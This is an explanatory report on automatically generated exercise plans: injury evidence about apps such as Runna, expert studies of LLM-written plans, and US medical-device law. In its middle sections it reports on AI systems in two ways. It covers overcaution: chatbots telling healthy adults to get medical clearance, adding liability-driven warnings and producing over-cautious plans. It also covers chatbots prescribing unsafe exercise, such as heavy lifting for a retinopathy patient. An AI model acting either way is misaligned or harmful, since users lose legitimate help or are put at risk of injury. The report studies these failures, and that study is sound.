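# Apps that prescribe exercise and health guidance automatically: regulation and liability for injuries

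## What is an automatically generated training prescription, and which kinds of law apply to it?

Apps that prescribe exercise automatically are consumer programs that tell a person how to train, and often how to sleep, eat or recover, without a coach, physiotherapist or doctor checking the advice for that person. They range from running apps that fill in a marathon schedule to chatbots that write a gym routine on request. Runna, a running app owned by the fitness network Strava, had about 2 million monthly users in early 2026, according to the5krunner's blog post *Runna* (2026). The same post relays press reports of injured users. In May 2026 Google took its AI health coach out of public preview and renamed the Fitbit app Google Health (Android Authority, 2026).

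Companies sell most of these apps as wellness apps, which are intended for fitness or a healthy lifestyle rather than for diagnosing or treating disease. As a result, regulators seldom examine them before sale, and an injured user has to turn to a consumer-protection agency or the courts.

### The parts of a training prescription

A training prescription is an instruction to one person on what exercise to do, how hard, how long, how often and how to progress. The word "prescription" does not imply that a doctor is involved, though people have long compared exercise with medicine. A sports physician at the Cleveland Clinic, for example, notes that both require deciding what to take, when, how much and for how long.

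Exercise professionals usually describe a prescription by its frequency, intensity, time and type (FITT). UConn's *What Is Exercise Prescription's F.I.T.T. Principle?* credits Linda Pescatello with developing the scheme as an associate editor of the American College of Sports Medicine's exercise guidelines. A longer version, which HPRC's *Use the FITT-VP principle to plan your workouts* recommends to US service members, adds volume and progression. Volume is the total load. Whitworth University's *Prescription Variables (FITT-VP Framework)* defines it as intensity multiplied by time and frequency, and warns that it can do harm when a planner sets each variable without regard to the others. Progression is how fast the variables increase. For example, "Run four times a week for 40 minutes at 70% of heart-rate reserve, and lengthen one run by five minutes each week" is a complete prescription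 in this sense.

A generated plan is a training prescription, or an item of health guidance, that software produces with no human professional reviewing it for that user. A plan can meet this definition even if professionals helped design it. Runna told TechRadar, in *Are AI training apps like Runna putting you at risk of injury?*, that its plans "are not created by AI" and that coaches design them before an algorithm fits them to each runner. The5krunner describes a mixture of coaching input, machine learning and generative AI. The disagreement hardly matters here, because in both accounts software makes the final adjustments for each runner.

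### How software produces a plan

In the oldest method, coaches write templates, sessions and fixed rules for combining the sessions. The user answers some questions, and the program picks a template, scales it and lays it out on a calendar. Decathlon's running app uses a catalogue of sessions by certified coaches, according to Kiprun Pacer's *How is my training plan generated*.

Runna's help pages explain its rules fairly clearly. A user first picks an ability level. *Adjusting Your Running Ability* describes a "Beginner" as someone who can cover 5 km without stopping in under an hour, and an "Elite" runner as someone who regularly runs half-marathons or further. The level determines the length of each run, the weekly distance and the progression of the speed sessions. The user also enters their average weekly distance over the past four weeks and their longest single run of the past month.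 *How to use and manage your current mileage settings* explains that the program caps volume and progression using the ability level and the number of running days. The caps depend on self-reported information, and a user whose mileage falls outside the permitted range can unlock a higher range by choosing a higher ability level. The program then adds the standard features of a marathon build-up, including a lighter week every three to six weeks and a taper (a reduction in training before the race). The user's ability level, mileage and available days would not reveal a heart condition or a weak bone.

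Wearable data can be used to adapt a starting plan. A watch or phone records a session, the program compares the record with the target, and a rule or statistical model changes what comes next. Runna does this mainly with pace. According to its *Marathon Training Plan Guide*, the app recommends a new pace when a runner is consistently ahead of or behind the target, and the runner may decline it. Its head coach, Steph Kessell, said in Tom's Guide's *Runna just announced a new partnership* that people who miss their paces get advice to slow down, while those running more than they committed to might be told they could do more. Adaptation can therefore raise the training load as well as lower it. Google's coach uses more signals. In an example from The Decoder, a poor night's sleep lowers the user's "Readiness Score", and the coach suggests changes to the workout.

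Sensors miss much of a runner's condition. Lily Canter, a running coach, told TechRadar that no plan of this kind, AI or off the shelf, can detect whether a runner is tired, stressed or eating badly, and she called the sleep data from wearables "really sketchy". A wrist sensor also doesn't register a sore shin. Runna has a button labelled "Not Feeling 100%" for illness and minor aches, but the user has to press it and then decide how far to cut back.

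The newest method uses a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, to write the plan. A user types a goal and some personal details, and the model generates a plan from the conversation and patterns in the text it was trained on. Consumer Reports' *How I Used AI to Get Back In Shape* describes one writer's use of the chatbots Gemini and Claude as a personal trainer. With a coach-written rule, the same answers give the same plan, and an engineer can set a hard limit on how fast distance increases. An LLM working alone may give different plans to two people with identical details, and it has no such limit unless its developer adds one.

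A general chatbot may or may not ask about injuries or medication before it answers. When Google's coach was still a Fitbit feature, Google told users that the ordinary Gemini app had no direct access to their health data, so any plan it gave them would be generic and based on what they typed. Users therefore have to decide what to tell the chatbot, and Canter thinks a runner needs quite a lot of experience to know what information to provide.

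Google's coach combines an LLM with wearable data. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes several AI agents with different roles. One handles the conversation and directs the others, one retrieves and analyses the user's data, writing code when necessary, and one acts as the fitness expert that generates the plan and later adapts it. Google lists inputs including heart rate, sleep, weight, exercise history, menstrual cycle data, age, sex, past conversations and, if the user chooses to share them, medical records from a healthcare provider. A coach with those records might have access to the user's medical prescriptions, but it may not use them when setting a particular target.

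Google uses extensive human evaluation to check its coaching system as a whole. Patel and Thng report more than a million human annotations and over 100,000 hours of evaluation by generalists and specialists, including cardiologists. But Google says that human reviewers read individual conversations only when a user submits feedback or separately agrees to research use, so the coach's plans also count as automatically generated.

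### A runner with the wrong numbers

A hypothetical 52-year-old woman with a resting heart rate of 60 beats per minute asks an app for a half-marathon plan. The app estimates her maximum heart rate with the common rule of 220 minus age, which gives 168. It subtracts her resting rate to get her heart-rate reserve, which is 108. It then adds 70% of that reserve to her resting rate to set a training target of about 136 beats per minute (0.7 × 108 + 60).

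The app uses an ordinary method, subtracting age from 220. Google's *Track your heart rate with your Fitbit device* shows the same calculation for a 45-year-old, and the formula is also the default in Garmin's *Fitness Goals*. But this woman takes a beta blocker, a common heart and blood-pressure drug that slows the heart, and her true maximum is 130 beats per minute. The app had no question about medication.

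| | What the app calculates | Her actual figures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum heart rate | 168 | 130 |
| Heart-rate reserve | 108 | 70 |
| Target at 70% of reserve | 136 | 109 |

The target is six beats per minute above the highest rate her heart can reach. People on beta blockers may never reach their target heart rate however hard they exercise, according to Mayo Clinic (2023), and a drug's exact effect cannot be known in advance. If she trusts the target, she will keep speeding up. Even at her maximum of 130 beats per minute, she would be at only 65% of the heart rate reserve the app has calculated, near the bottom of Google's vigorous zone, and the display would still show that she could work harder. As alternatives, Mayo Clinic suggests an exercise stress test or a scale on which people rate how hard the effort feels.

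Her case is possible but not very typical. Almaadawy, Uretsky and colleagues (2024) report in *Target Heart Rate Formulas for Exercise Stress Testing* that beta blockers usually lower heart rate by 10 to 15 beats, while the gap here is 38. They also note that maximum heart rate can differ by 20 to 30 beats among people of the same age, so a woman with a naturally low maximum of 145 would end up at 130 if the drug lowered it by another 15. With the drug effect alone, her maximum would be 153. She could then reach a target of 136, but only by using a little over 80% of her reserve instead of the intended 70%.

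A better formula would not help her, because it would still not account for the drug. Birnbaumer, Traninger and colleagues compared cycling tests from 535 people on beta blockers with tests from 535 healthy people matched for age and sex in *Pattern of the Heart Rate Performance Curve in Subjects with Beta-Blocker Treatment* (2021). Exercise became very hard at 79% of maximum heart rate in the treated women and 84% in the untreated women. The same percentage of maximum heart rate therefore means a different effort in the two groups, even when the maximum is correct. They concluded that a percentage of maximum power output was a steadier guide. They had no information on doses, which may be why the average difference in maximum heart rate was small, around 5 beats per minute for a man of 59.

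Pre-participation screening, which uses questions or tests to find people who need medical advice before they exercise, would have caught the problem. Taking a beta blocker is a sign that a person may have a contraindication, a condition that makes a particular exercise or treatment unsafe for them, but the drug is not itself a contraindication.

The plan has a second fault, in its progression. Her longest run in the past month was 8 km, and the app schedules 11 km, a rise of 37.5%. In a cohort of about 5,200 runners, *How much running is too much?* (2025) found more overuse injuries when a single run exceeded the longest of the previous 30 days by over 10%. The rate was between 1.5 and 2.3 times as high, depending on the size of the jump. Week-to-week change in distance showed no such relationship, so an app that watched only weekly totals could miss the risk. (Runna does ask for the longest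 recent run, and the app in this example is not Runna.)

Some weeks later she develops a stress fracture, a small crack in a bone from repeated loading. The jump in distance seems the more likely cause, since the heart-rate error could have contributed only by making her run harder. But a higher injury rate across thousands of runners cannot prove that she would have avoided the fracture on a gentler plan.

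### Which law applies, and when

Medical-device law is the kind of law that can control an app before it is sold. A medical device is a product, which may be software alone, that the law regulates because its maker intends a medical use. Intended use means the purpose the maker gives the product, judged from its claims, labelling, design and the circumstances of sale. If the woman's app counts as a device, its maker may have to show a regulator or an approved assessor, before selling it, that it is safe and does what it should. If it is a wellness app, the maker generally doesn't have to do this. Companies word their material with this distinction in mind. For example, the announcement by Patel and Thng includes a note that the coach is "Not a medical device" and is for general wellness and fitness only. Such a note is evidence of intended use, but the product's other claims and its design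 also count.

Consumer protection law covers what companies say about their products and, for some products, whether they are safe to sell. It applies to wellness apps too, and agencies mostly use it once a product is on the market. When Runna tells users that accurate mileage figures lay the foundation for "a safe, effective training plan", an agency could ask whether the claim is true and what evidence supports it. The agency acts for the public and chooses its own cases, so the injured runner can complain but cannot make it investigate. An order to change an advertisement does not pay her medical bills, but some consumer statutes let individuals sue.

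She would normally seek compensation through a private claim, for which three legal grounds are available in principle, including negligence and strict product liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person or firm would have taken. It requires a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone. She would argue that a careful company asks about heart medication and limits the increase from one long run to the next. Strict product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless. She would argue that the plan or the software itself was defective. This claim works only if the law treats an app, or the advice it gives, as a product. She can often argue both negligence and strict product liability on the same facts, and neither requires the app to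 be a medical device.

Contract law enforces the promises between her and the company. If the terms or the sales pages promised a plan suited to her condition, she may be able to claim that the company broke its promise. The terms usually also protect the company. Runtastic (2025), which runs the adidas Running app, tells users in its terms to always consult their doctor, and a company with a clause like that can argue that it warned her and she trained anyway.

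## How often do these plans injure people or contain unsafe advice?

No published study gives an injury rate for people who follow generated plans, so nobody knows how often the plans cause harm. Some of the evidence concerns injuries in runners, but it rarely shows what the plan contributed. The rest is mainly experts' ratings of plans that LLMs wrote, usually for invented patients. These ratings can identify dangerous plans, but they don't measure injuries.

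### Complaints about Runna

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that physical therapists were seeing several Runna-related injuries a week. According to the5krunner, these included stress fractures, shin splints (pain along the shin bone) and Achilles tendinopathy (a painful overload of the tendon above the heel). All three are typical of runners who increase their training faster than their bodies can adapt.

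Gupte, a knee surgeon at Imperial College London who treats runners, points out in *Do running apps cause injuries?* that heart and lung fitness improves within weeks, while tendon, bone and cartilage take months to adapt. An app might therefore push people too fast, because a plan based on a recent race time reflects how fast someone can run, not whether their shin bone is ready for the sessions that follow.

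The Times has carried similar complaints from a coach, who said that about one in five of her clients had previously used an app, and a physiotherapist, who said that about half of her new running clients were following app plans. Gupte thinks that neither figure can show causation, because neither comes with a denominator. The physiotherapist's figure could arise whether app users are injured at the same rate as other runners or at a much higher one. In a town of 1,000 runners where half use the app and 40% of users and non-users alike get hurt, half of the injured runners will be app users even though the app makes no difference. If only 250 runners used the app and they still made up half of the 400 injured, 80% of app users would have been hurt, compared with 27% of the others.

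Gupte also notes that most of the critics in the coverage were running coaches, who compete with the app, and that at least one was developing a rival product. The well-known runner whose stress fracture started the debate attributes the fracture to her own intensive training. Still, clinicians and coaches are most likely to notice a real pattern first, and several describe the same injuries.

Runna has changed its product since the complaints began. It now lets users reduce the intensity of a plan. In mid-February it relaunched its programmes for new and returning runners to emphasise gradual progression, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Runna revamps beginner plans with flexible guidance* (2026), which also reports that nearly half of Runna's users call themselves new or beginner runners. The app now asks about injury history at sign-up. In August the company commissioned Loughborough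 University to review how its plans increase pace and distance and build in recovery. The first changes, a longer return to training after a holiday break and a cap on one session a week in seven-day plans, were live by 12 November, according to the5krunner's *Runna’s Loughborough review targets its injury-prone areas* (2026).

These changes show that Runna could make its plans gentler without much difficulty, but they do not prove that the earlier plans were too hard, since a company may revise a product to improve it or to respond to bad publicity. The5krunner's stronger criticism is that a company with so many users and access to their wearable data could have looked for signs of overload before therapists saw the resulting injuries.

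Runna's head coach, quoted by endurance.biz, defended the app with the company's estimate that its users report 43% fewer injuries per 1,000 hours of training than a 2015 benchmark from the journal Sports Medicine. The benchmark is a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, and it gives two rates, 17.8 injuries per 1,000 hours for novice runners and 7.7 for recreational runners. Runna hasn't said which one it used. The5krunner calculates that Runna's rate would be about 10.1 if it used the novice figure and 4.4 if it used the recreational one.

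The choice of benchmark more than doubles the estimated injury rate. A person who runs three hours a week for 16 weeks, or 48 hours in total, would expect about 0.5 injuries at the higher rate and 0.2 at the lower. A rate of 10.1 per 1,000 hours would also be about 30% above the benchmark for recreational runners, so if Runna used the novice figure, its more experienced users might be doing worse than their peers. The comparison is also weak because injury rates depend heavily on what counts as an injury, and people who get hurt and cancel their subscription may never report it.

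### How often runners get hurt anyway

Running injures many people whatever plan they follow. The5krunner cites a study of people training for the Utrecht marathon and half-marathon in which nine in ten reported an injury or illness over 16 weeks. In a study of New York City Marathon runners, 48% had an injury that interfered with training, and around 9% had one that stopped them finishing. The Utrecht figure is so much higher partly because it includes illness.

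The larger Garmin-RUNSAFE study followed runners who wore Garmin watches. *Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics to Better Understand Who Is More Likely to Sustain Running‐Related Injuries Than Others* reports that 57.8% of the study's 7,391 participants had been injured by the time they had run 1,000 km. At 40 km a week, that distance takes about six months.

At these rates, any popular app will have users who report injuries, even if its plans are no worse than others. In another analysis of the Garmin runners, 35% got hurt over a year and a half. The same share of Runna's 2 million users would be 700,000 people.

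Comparing injury counts in app users and other runners would not show whether the apps cause injuries, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect injury. Nearly half of Runna's users, for example, are beginners, who have a high injury rate to start with. In the Garmin data, runners who trained seven times a week had an injury risk 47 percentage points lower at 1,000 km than the comparison group. This may be because runners who get hurt easily seldom manage to train every day, and because daily runners cover 1,000 km in fewer weeks, rather than because daily running protects people.

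The same study looked at structured running programmes of any kind, not just those from apps. Its abstract lists runners on a programme among those with the fewest injuries, but gives the difference as plus 4.4 percentage points, while the other low-injury groups have minus signs. The direction of the effect is therefore unclear.

Gupte says it would help to compare injuries among app users with those among similar runners following a magazine plan, a club schedule or a human coach's plan over the same training period. He says nobody has published such a comparison, and the5krunner still reported no peer-reviewed one in its November 2026 update. A randomised trial with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of runners injured from 50% on an ordinary plan to 60% on an app. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more people, though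 Runna has plenty of users to recruit from.

### Sudden increases in a single run

The best evidence about which plans are risky comes from *How much running is too much?*, a 2025 study by Frandsen and colleagues that found more injuries after a sudden jump in the length of a single run. It used data from Garmin-RUNSAFE, for which researchers recruited adults at all levels between July and December 2019 and followed them for up to 18 months (*Runners with a high body mass index and previous running‐related problems*). Watches recorded the runs, and participants reported injuries in weekly questionnaires. Garmin helped with recruitment but had no influence on the design, analysis or writing, according to Aarhus University's *Everything we thought about running injury development was wrong, study shows*.

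The analysis covered 5,205 runners and 588,071 runs, and 1,820 runners (35%) were injured. The researchers compared each run's distance with the runner's longest run in the previous 30 days. They reported the result as a hazard ratio, which is the injury rate with a jump in distance of a given size divided by the rate without one. The distance bands in this table come from SciTechDaily.

| Increase over the longest run of the past 30 days | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
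|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 1.64 | 1.31 to 2.05 |
| 30–100% | 1.52 | 1.16 to 2.00 |
| More than 100% | 2.28 | 1.50 to 3.48 |

All three intervals lie above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the higher rates. The middle ratio is slightly lower than the first, but their intervals overlap so much that the study doesn't establish which band has the higher injury rate. The hypothetical runner's increase from 8 km to 11 km falls in the middle band, though a court would still have to decide what a ratio of 1.52 means for an individual runner's fracture.

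Most runs with a jump in distance do not end in injury. The study recorded about 3.1 injuries per 1,000 runs overall. With that as a rough baseline, a ratio of 1.52 gives about 4.7 injuries per 1,000 runs, and a run more than twice as long as the runner's longest recent run gives about 7. The risk to one person from one session is therefore small, but it becomes more serious when a plan schedules such jumps repeatedly or for hundreds of thousands of users.

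Ten per cent is not a safe limit either. SciTechDaily reports that the injury rate also rose with increases of between 1% and 10%. In a post on the BJSM blog, the researchers suggest that a safe increase may be far below 10%, but say other studies still need to confirm the finding. The study was observational, so something else about long runs could explain part of the effect. For example, some of the biggest jumps may have been races, in which people also run harder than usual. The participants were 46 years old on average and only 22% were women, so the ratios may not apply closely to a 25-year-old beginner.

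The study casts doubt on the load measures that many apps and watches use. Week-to-week change in distance did not predict injury, and runners with a higher acute:chronic workload ratio, which compares recent load with load over a longer period, had fewer injuries. Gupte reports that the researchers questioned how the technology industry had put load guidance into practice. He adds that the finding is equally a problem for human coaches, many of whom limit weekly increases in distance to 10%.

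Many conventional plans would exceed a strict 10% limit on increases in the longest run. A runner whose longest recent run is 5 km would need 16 successive increases of 10% to reach half-marathon distance. With one long run a week and no lighter weeks, that takes almost four months, and many published schedules are shorter. So although a jump of more than 10% is a known risk factor, it does not distinguish a careless app from an ordinary coach.

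After several weeks off, a runner's longest run of the past 30 days may be very short or missing, so a plan that resumes where it stopped will schedule a large jump in distance. Gupte advises runners to check for this themselves, whatever the plan prescribes. Runna addresses the same problem with a longer return after a holiday, but it has not published figures on whether this reduces injuries.

Some users have risks that no distance rule would catch. Gupte worries most about people who have had knee surgery. After a ligament reconstruction, many runners still move unevenly long after they have been cleared to run, and a 10 km time doesn't show this. He thinks Runna's new questions about injury history are sensible, but doubts that a questionnaire can replace an examination for these people.

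### Unsafe advice in plans written by LLMs

Researchers have studied LLM plans more directly than coaching apps. *The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest summary, is a systematic review of 24 studies published up to June 2025. In eleven of them, experts judged LLM output, usually for hypothetical people. Seven were about how users respond to such systems, and in the other six, people followed a programme.

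He and colleagues found safety flaws in 14 of the 24 studies (58%). They called a recommendation unsafe if it contained something absolutely contraindicated for the person, promoted a hazardous technique without warning, or left out necessary pre-participation screening. This definition covers faults of very different seriousness, from a gentle walking plan given to a heart patient without asking about symptoms to a plan that could blind someone.

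The 58% is a share of studies, not of plans, and a study could count because of one bad plan among many. Some of the 24 studies did not test training plans. One consisted of interviews with adults with severe obesity about what they would want from a future AI system, and another compared ways of presenting fitness-tracker data. The review's table of quality and safety findings covers the 11 expert evaluations, and only eight of those describe a concern, even counting excessive caution as one. The article does not identify all 14 studies behind the 58%.

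The individual examples are more informative than the percentage. In one study, GPT-4o wrote a high-intensity interval plan for a fictional patient with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The plan included heavy lifting and rapid head movements, with no warning. These activities sharply raise the pressure in the eye and could detach the retina, according to He and colleagues. In another study, GPT-4 often suggested exercises such as heavy deadlifts to people who had had a slipped disc in the lower back, without telling them how to modify the movement. In a third, chatbots set starting loads and heart-rate zones that were too high for an obese beginner.

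Only a few of the studies dealt with running. In the most relevant one, ten endurance coaches rated three ChatGPT plans for a fictional runner, each written from a different amount of information. More detail produced a better plan, but the coaches still thought the best one progressed too quickly. Therapists make the same complaint about Runna, but the coaches did not rate any Runna plans.

The chatbots did well in some tests. Sixteen experts rated GPT-4's plans for people with previous injuries higher than plans by personal trainers. In a study of cardiac rehabilitation, GPT-4 wrote better short prompts to encourage activity than health professionals or laypeople did, although these prompts are much simpler than a training plan.

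The review's summary of the six programme trials needs a correction. According to its abstract, LLM plans were inferior in five of six comparisons with human experts. Its own table of results shows something different:

| Participants | What the AI plan was compared with | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 untrained men | A personal trainer's supervised programme | The trainer's programme |
| 87 untrained students | A human-made programme | The human-made programme |
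| 43 college volleyball players | A human-made programme | The human-made programme |
| 30 blind students with flat feet | Ordinary physical education classes | The AI plan |
| 9 overweight students | No programme | The AI plan |
| 10 swimmers | The same LLM without a document-search feature | The LLM with the feature |

The six trials measured fitness or skill, such as strength, balance or jumping height, and were far too small to compare injury rates. Only three compared an LLM plan with a human one, and the human plan produced better results in all three. In one of these, which studied untrained men, the trainer also supervised the sessions and adjusted the programme, so the result reflects the value of supervision as well as the quality of the plan. The other three trials favoured the AI tool or an enhanced version of it, but compared it with much weaker alternatives.

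He and colleagues propose a traffic-light system for using LLMs. A healthy 30-year-old who wants a 5 km schedule is in the green zone and may use a chatbot for ideas. A 55-year-old with controlled high blood pressure is in the amber zone, where a professional must approve any plan before the person starts. The woman in the earlier example would probably be in the amber zone too if she took her beta blocker for blood pressure. Professional bodies have not adopted the system as a standard.

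### Too much caution

A chatbot can also give bad advice by sending too many people to the doctor. In *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot*, Zaleski, Berkowsky and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for exercise recommendations for 26 groups, including healthy adults, pregnant women and people with heart failure, and compared the answers with the American College of Sports Medicine's guidelines.

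Of the 161 pieces of chatbot content that were checked, 146 (90.7%) were accurate. Eight of the 15 errors concerned medical clearance, such as advice that healthy adults consult a health professional before starting a new routine. The guidelines allow inactive but healthy people without symptoms to begin light or moderate exercise without clearance.

Telling everyone to see a doctor does not injure anyone directly, but it can put people off exercise or lead them to make an unnecessary appointment. It also weakens the warning for those who need it. A woman on heart medication, for example, has no reason to think that the advice is meant particularly for her. Zaleski and colleagues noticed a recurring concern with liability and safety in the chatbot's answers, and a developer worried about lawsuits may see little reason to remove the warning.

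The answers also contained only 41.2% of the content that a full recommendation should have, and none gave complete information on training volume. Among its other errors, the chatbot recommended aerobic exercise on two more days a week than it should have for people with Alzheimer's disease, and on five more for people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain.

The same model can be too cautious and still give dangerous advice. The study that reported GPT-4 recommending heavy deadlifts for people with back problems also reported that it put safety so far ahead of training that its plans might not work. A general instruction to be careful may therefore add warnings without removing unsafe exercises.

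### Tests of newer models

Most of this research tested models that are now outdated. Zaleski and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in March 2023, and most of the models in the 2026 review were versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. LLMs have improved greatly since then, so the old error rates are a poor guide to what a chatbot would write today. Two studies from 2026 used later models, though neither model is among the strongest now available.

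*AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 in November 2025 on three invented patients: one with type 2 diabetes and obesity, one with knee arthritis and a risk of falling, and one recovering from colon cancer surgery. The researchers wrote three prompts for each patient: a minimal one, one that included exercise guidelines and contraindications, and a highly structured one with a required safety section. They ran each prompt five times, which gave 45 plans. Three specialists with doctorates scored every plan from 1 to 5 on ten qualities.

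The average safety score was 3.69 with the minimal prompt, 4.07 with the prompt that contained the guidelines, and 3.69 with the structured prompt, so longer instructions did not reliably make the plans safer. The minimal prompt is closest to what an ordinary user would type, and few users would paste in professional guidelines.

The specialists barely agreed with each other. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean almost none, they scored 0.139 overall and 0.201 for safety. One consistently gave lower marks than the other two. Each specialist was consistent across the ten qualities, which suggests that they applied different standards rather than scoring carelessly. According to the researchers, some prioritized strictly avoiding contraindications, while others prioritized whether the plan was practical and progressed well.

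This disagreement makes all the ratings less reliable. Three other raters might have given a noticeably different score from 3.69. Choi and colleagues also included no plans by human professionals, so there is no way to tell whether a physiotherapist's plan would have scored higher. In a lawsuit, each side might well find a qualified expert to support its view of the same plan, at least where the fault is less obvious than recommending heavy lifting to someone with a damaged retina.

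The most favourable result comes from Perrero, Gardalini and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation*. In March 2026 they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for 30-day exercise programmes for five simulated heart patients, including a man two weeks after a heart attack and a woman with heart failure. A cardiologist and an exercise physiologist, each with over ten years' experience in cardiac rehabilitation, found nothing overtly unsafe, and the average safety score rounded to 5.0 out of 5.

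One patient, a man with an irregular heartbeat, took a beta blocker. The model set his exercise intensity mainly by how hard it should feel and avoided sudden bursts of effort. Setting intensity by effort would have prevented the impossible heart-rate target in the earlier example.

However, the researchers' prompt gave the model a lot of help. It told the model to put safety above all else, follow current cardiac guidelines and state clearly how hard each session should feel, and it supplied the diagnosis and other clinical details. Five plans is also a very small sample. Even if 45% of such plans were unsafe, all five would be safe about one time in twenty.

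Better models should make fewer mistakes like the one in the retinopathy plan, where the model had the diagnosis but did not use it. They can do less about missing information. In almost all of these tests, the researchers stated the relevant disease or injury in the prompt, but a real user may not mention it, may not realise that it matters or may not yet have a diagnosis. A chatbot can reduce this risk by asking about symptoms, medication and past injuries before it writes a plan. To test this, researchers would have to start with a user who leaves something out.

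## When is an exercise or health-guidance app a medical device in the United States?

An exercise app is a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it for a medical use and Congress has not excluded that kind of software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has almost no power over an app marketed only for fitness, even if its exercise plans are dangerous. An app that mentions a disease may legally be a device, but the FDA has said it will not enforce the device rules against many of these apps. The full rules mostly affect apps that go further, such as those marketed to treat arthritis.

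### The definition of a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device, and FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the definition. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. It is also a device if its maker intends it "to affect the structure or any function of the body", unless it works by chemical action or through the metabolism, as a drug does.

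The part about structure and function is very broad. A strength programme aims to enlarge muscles, and a marathon plan aims to change how the heart and lungs work, so on those words alone almost any training app could be a device. Until 2019, FDA listed software that made exercise suggestions among the products that might be devices but that it chose not to regulate. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) moved this software to the list of things that are not devices, because Congress had changed the law.

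Whether an app is a medical device usually depends on its intended use. Under FDA's regulations, intended use depends on the maker's objective intent, so a company can't determine it just by stating a purpose in the small print.

The test also applies to each function separately. FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, tells them to begin by identifying every function in a product. Suppose a watch app has an electrocardiogram reader, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a half-marathon planner. The reader is a device, but the planner normally is not. When FDA reviews the reader, it may consider whether the planner affects how the reader works, but it cannot regulate the planner. For example, it could not object that the plan lengthens its long runs too quickly.

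### The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 520(o)(1)(B), a software function is not a device if its purpose is "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition.

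Both conditions concern the app's purpose rather than its risk. If its maker promises only fitness, an app falls outside the definition whether it adds five minutes to a weekly walk or doubles a beginner's longest run every week. The app in the earlier example, which gave a woman on a beta blocker a heart-rate target she could not reach, would also fall outside it. The lack of a question about medication makes it a worse app but does not give it a medical purpose.

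The exclusion covers only software. A wristband or chest strap sold for fitness may still meet the definition of a device, and its maker then has to rely on FDA's policy rather than the statute.

Section 520(o)(3) lets FDA bring some software back under regulation if it finds that using the software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must also publish a proposed order with its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. This power covers only the functions in subparagraphs (C), (D) and (E), which are certain patient records, the transfer and display of test results, and some software that supports health professionals' decisions. Healthy-lifestyle software is in subparagraph (B), so FDA cannot use the power against a fitness app.

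In a footnote to its 2019 document, FDA wrote that the power in section 520(o)(3) applies to subparagraphs (A) to (D), which would include wellness software. That reading conflicts with the statute's wording. The document is not binding, and a court would follow the statute.

Section 520(o)(4)(C) preserves FDA's authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the most strictly regulated class of device. FDA reads the clause as applying to healthy-lifestyle software as well, and the text supports that reading because the clause is not limited to particular subparagraphs.

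The class III criteria in govinfo's *Classification of devices intended for human use* are hard for a training app to meet. First, there must be too little information to show that the general rules for all devices, or special rules for that type of device, would make the product reasonably safe and effective. Second, the product must either have an important role in sustaining life or preventing impairment of health, or present "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

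FDA might persuade a court that a careless plan generator presents such a risk. It would still have to explain why a special rule, such as a compulsory question about heart medication or a limit on the length of the next run, would not be enough to control it. If one would, the app does not meet the class III criteria, and the exclusion still applies. FDA could reply that nobody has shown which limits prevent injuries. Even so, FDA would find it harder to regulate an app with an obvious and fixable fault than one whose dangers nobody knows how to control.

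### The 2026 wellness policy

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document issued on 6 January 2026, covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that present a low risk to users and other people. FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the device rules.

FDA accepts two kinds of wellness claim. The first concerns matters such as fitness, weight, sleep or stress, and mentions no disease. The second links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, but may say only that the lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. Peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional organisations must also show that the link is generally accepted.

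The agency uses three questions to judge risk:

1. Does the product pierce the skin or a mucous membrane?
2. Is it an implant?
3. Does it involve an intervention or technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply, as lasers and radiation do?

A single "yes" disqualifies the product. FDA also advises makers to consider whether it already actively regulates products of the same type.

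Software that promises only fitness does not have to meet the low-risk condition, because the statute excludes it from the device definition and FDA cannot use a guidance document to bring it back in. FDA still considers software a device if it claims to help reduce the risk of a disease, because preventing or mitigating disease is part of its purpose. The maker of such software relies on FDA's policy and therefore has to meet the low-risk condition. FDA could change that policy without any action by Congress.

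It is doubtful whether a dangerous training plan would fail the third question. FDA's examples of higher-risk products are sunlamps, implants, lasers, electrical stimulation of the nervous system and a blood test, all of which endanger users physically rather than through bad advice. However, a training programme is an intervention in the ordinary sense of the word, and it can hurt people.

The blood-test example comes closest to an automatically generated exercise plan. The product measures lactic acid and suggests how athletes can improve their performance. FDA would not treat it as low risk, but only because drawing blood from a vein pierces the skin and could cause an infection. The agency raises no concern about the suggestions, although following them might well injure an athlete.

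None of FDA's nine worked examples of wellness products writes a workout plan. The exercise examples are all monitoring or recording products: an app that logs cardiovascular workouts, a monitor for pulse and blood oxygen while hiking, a wristband that assesses activity and recovery, and a sensor that shows elite athletes their lactate and electrolyte levels. FDA acknowledges that the workout log could be inaccurate but does not consider this a reason for regulatory controls.

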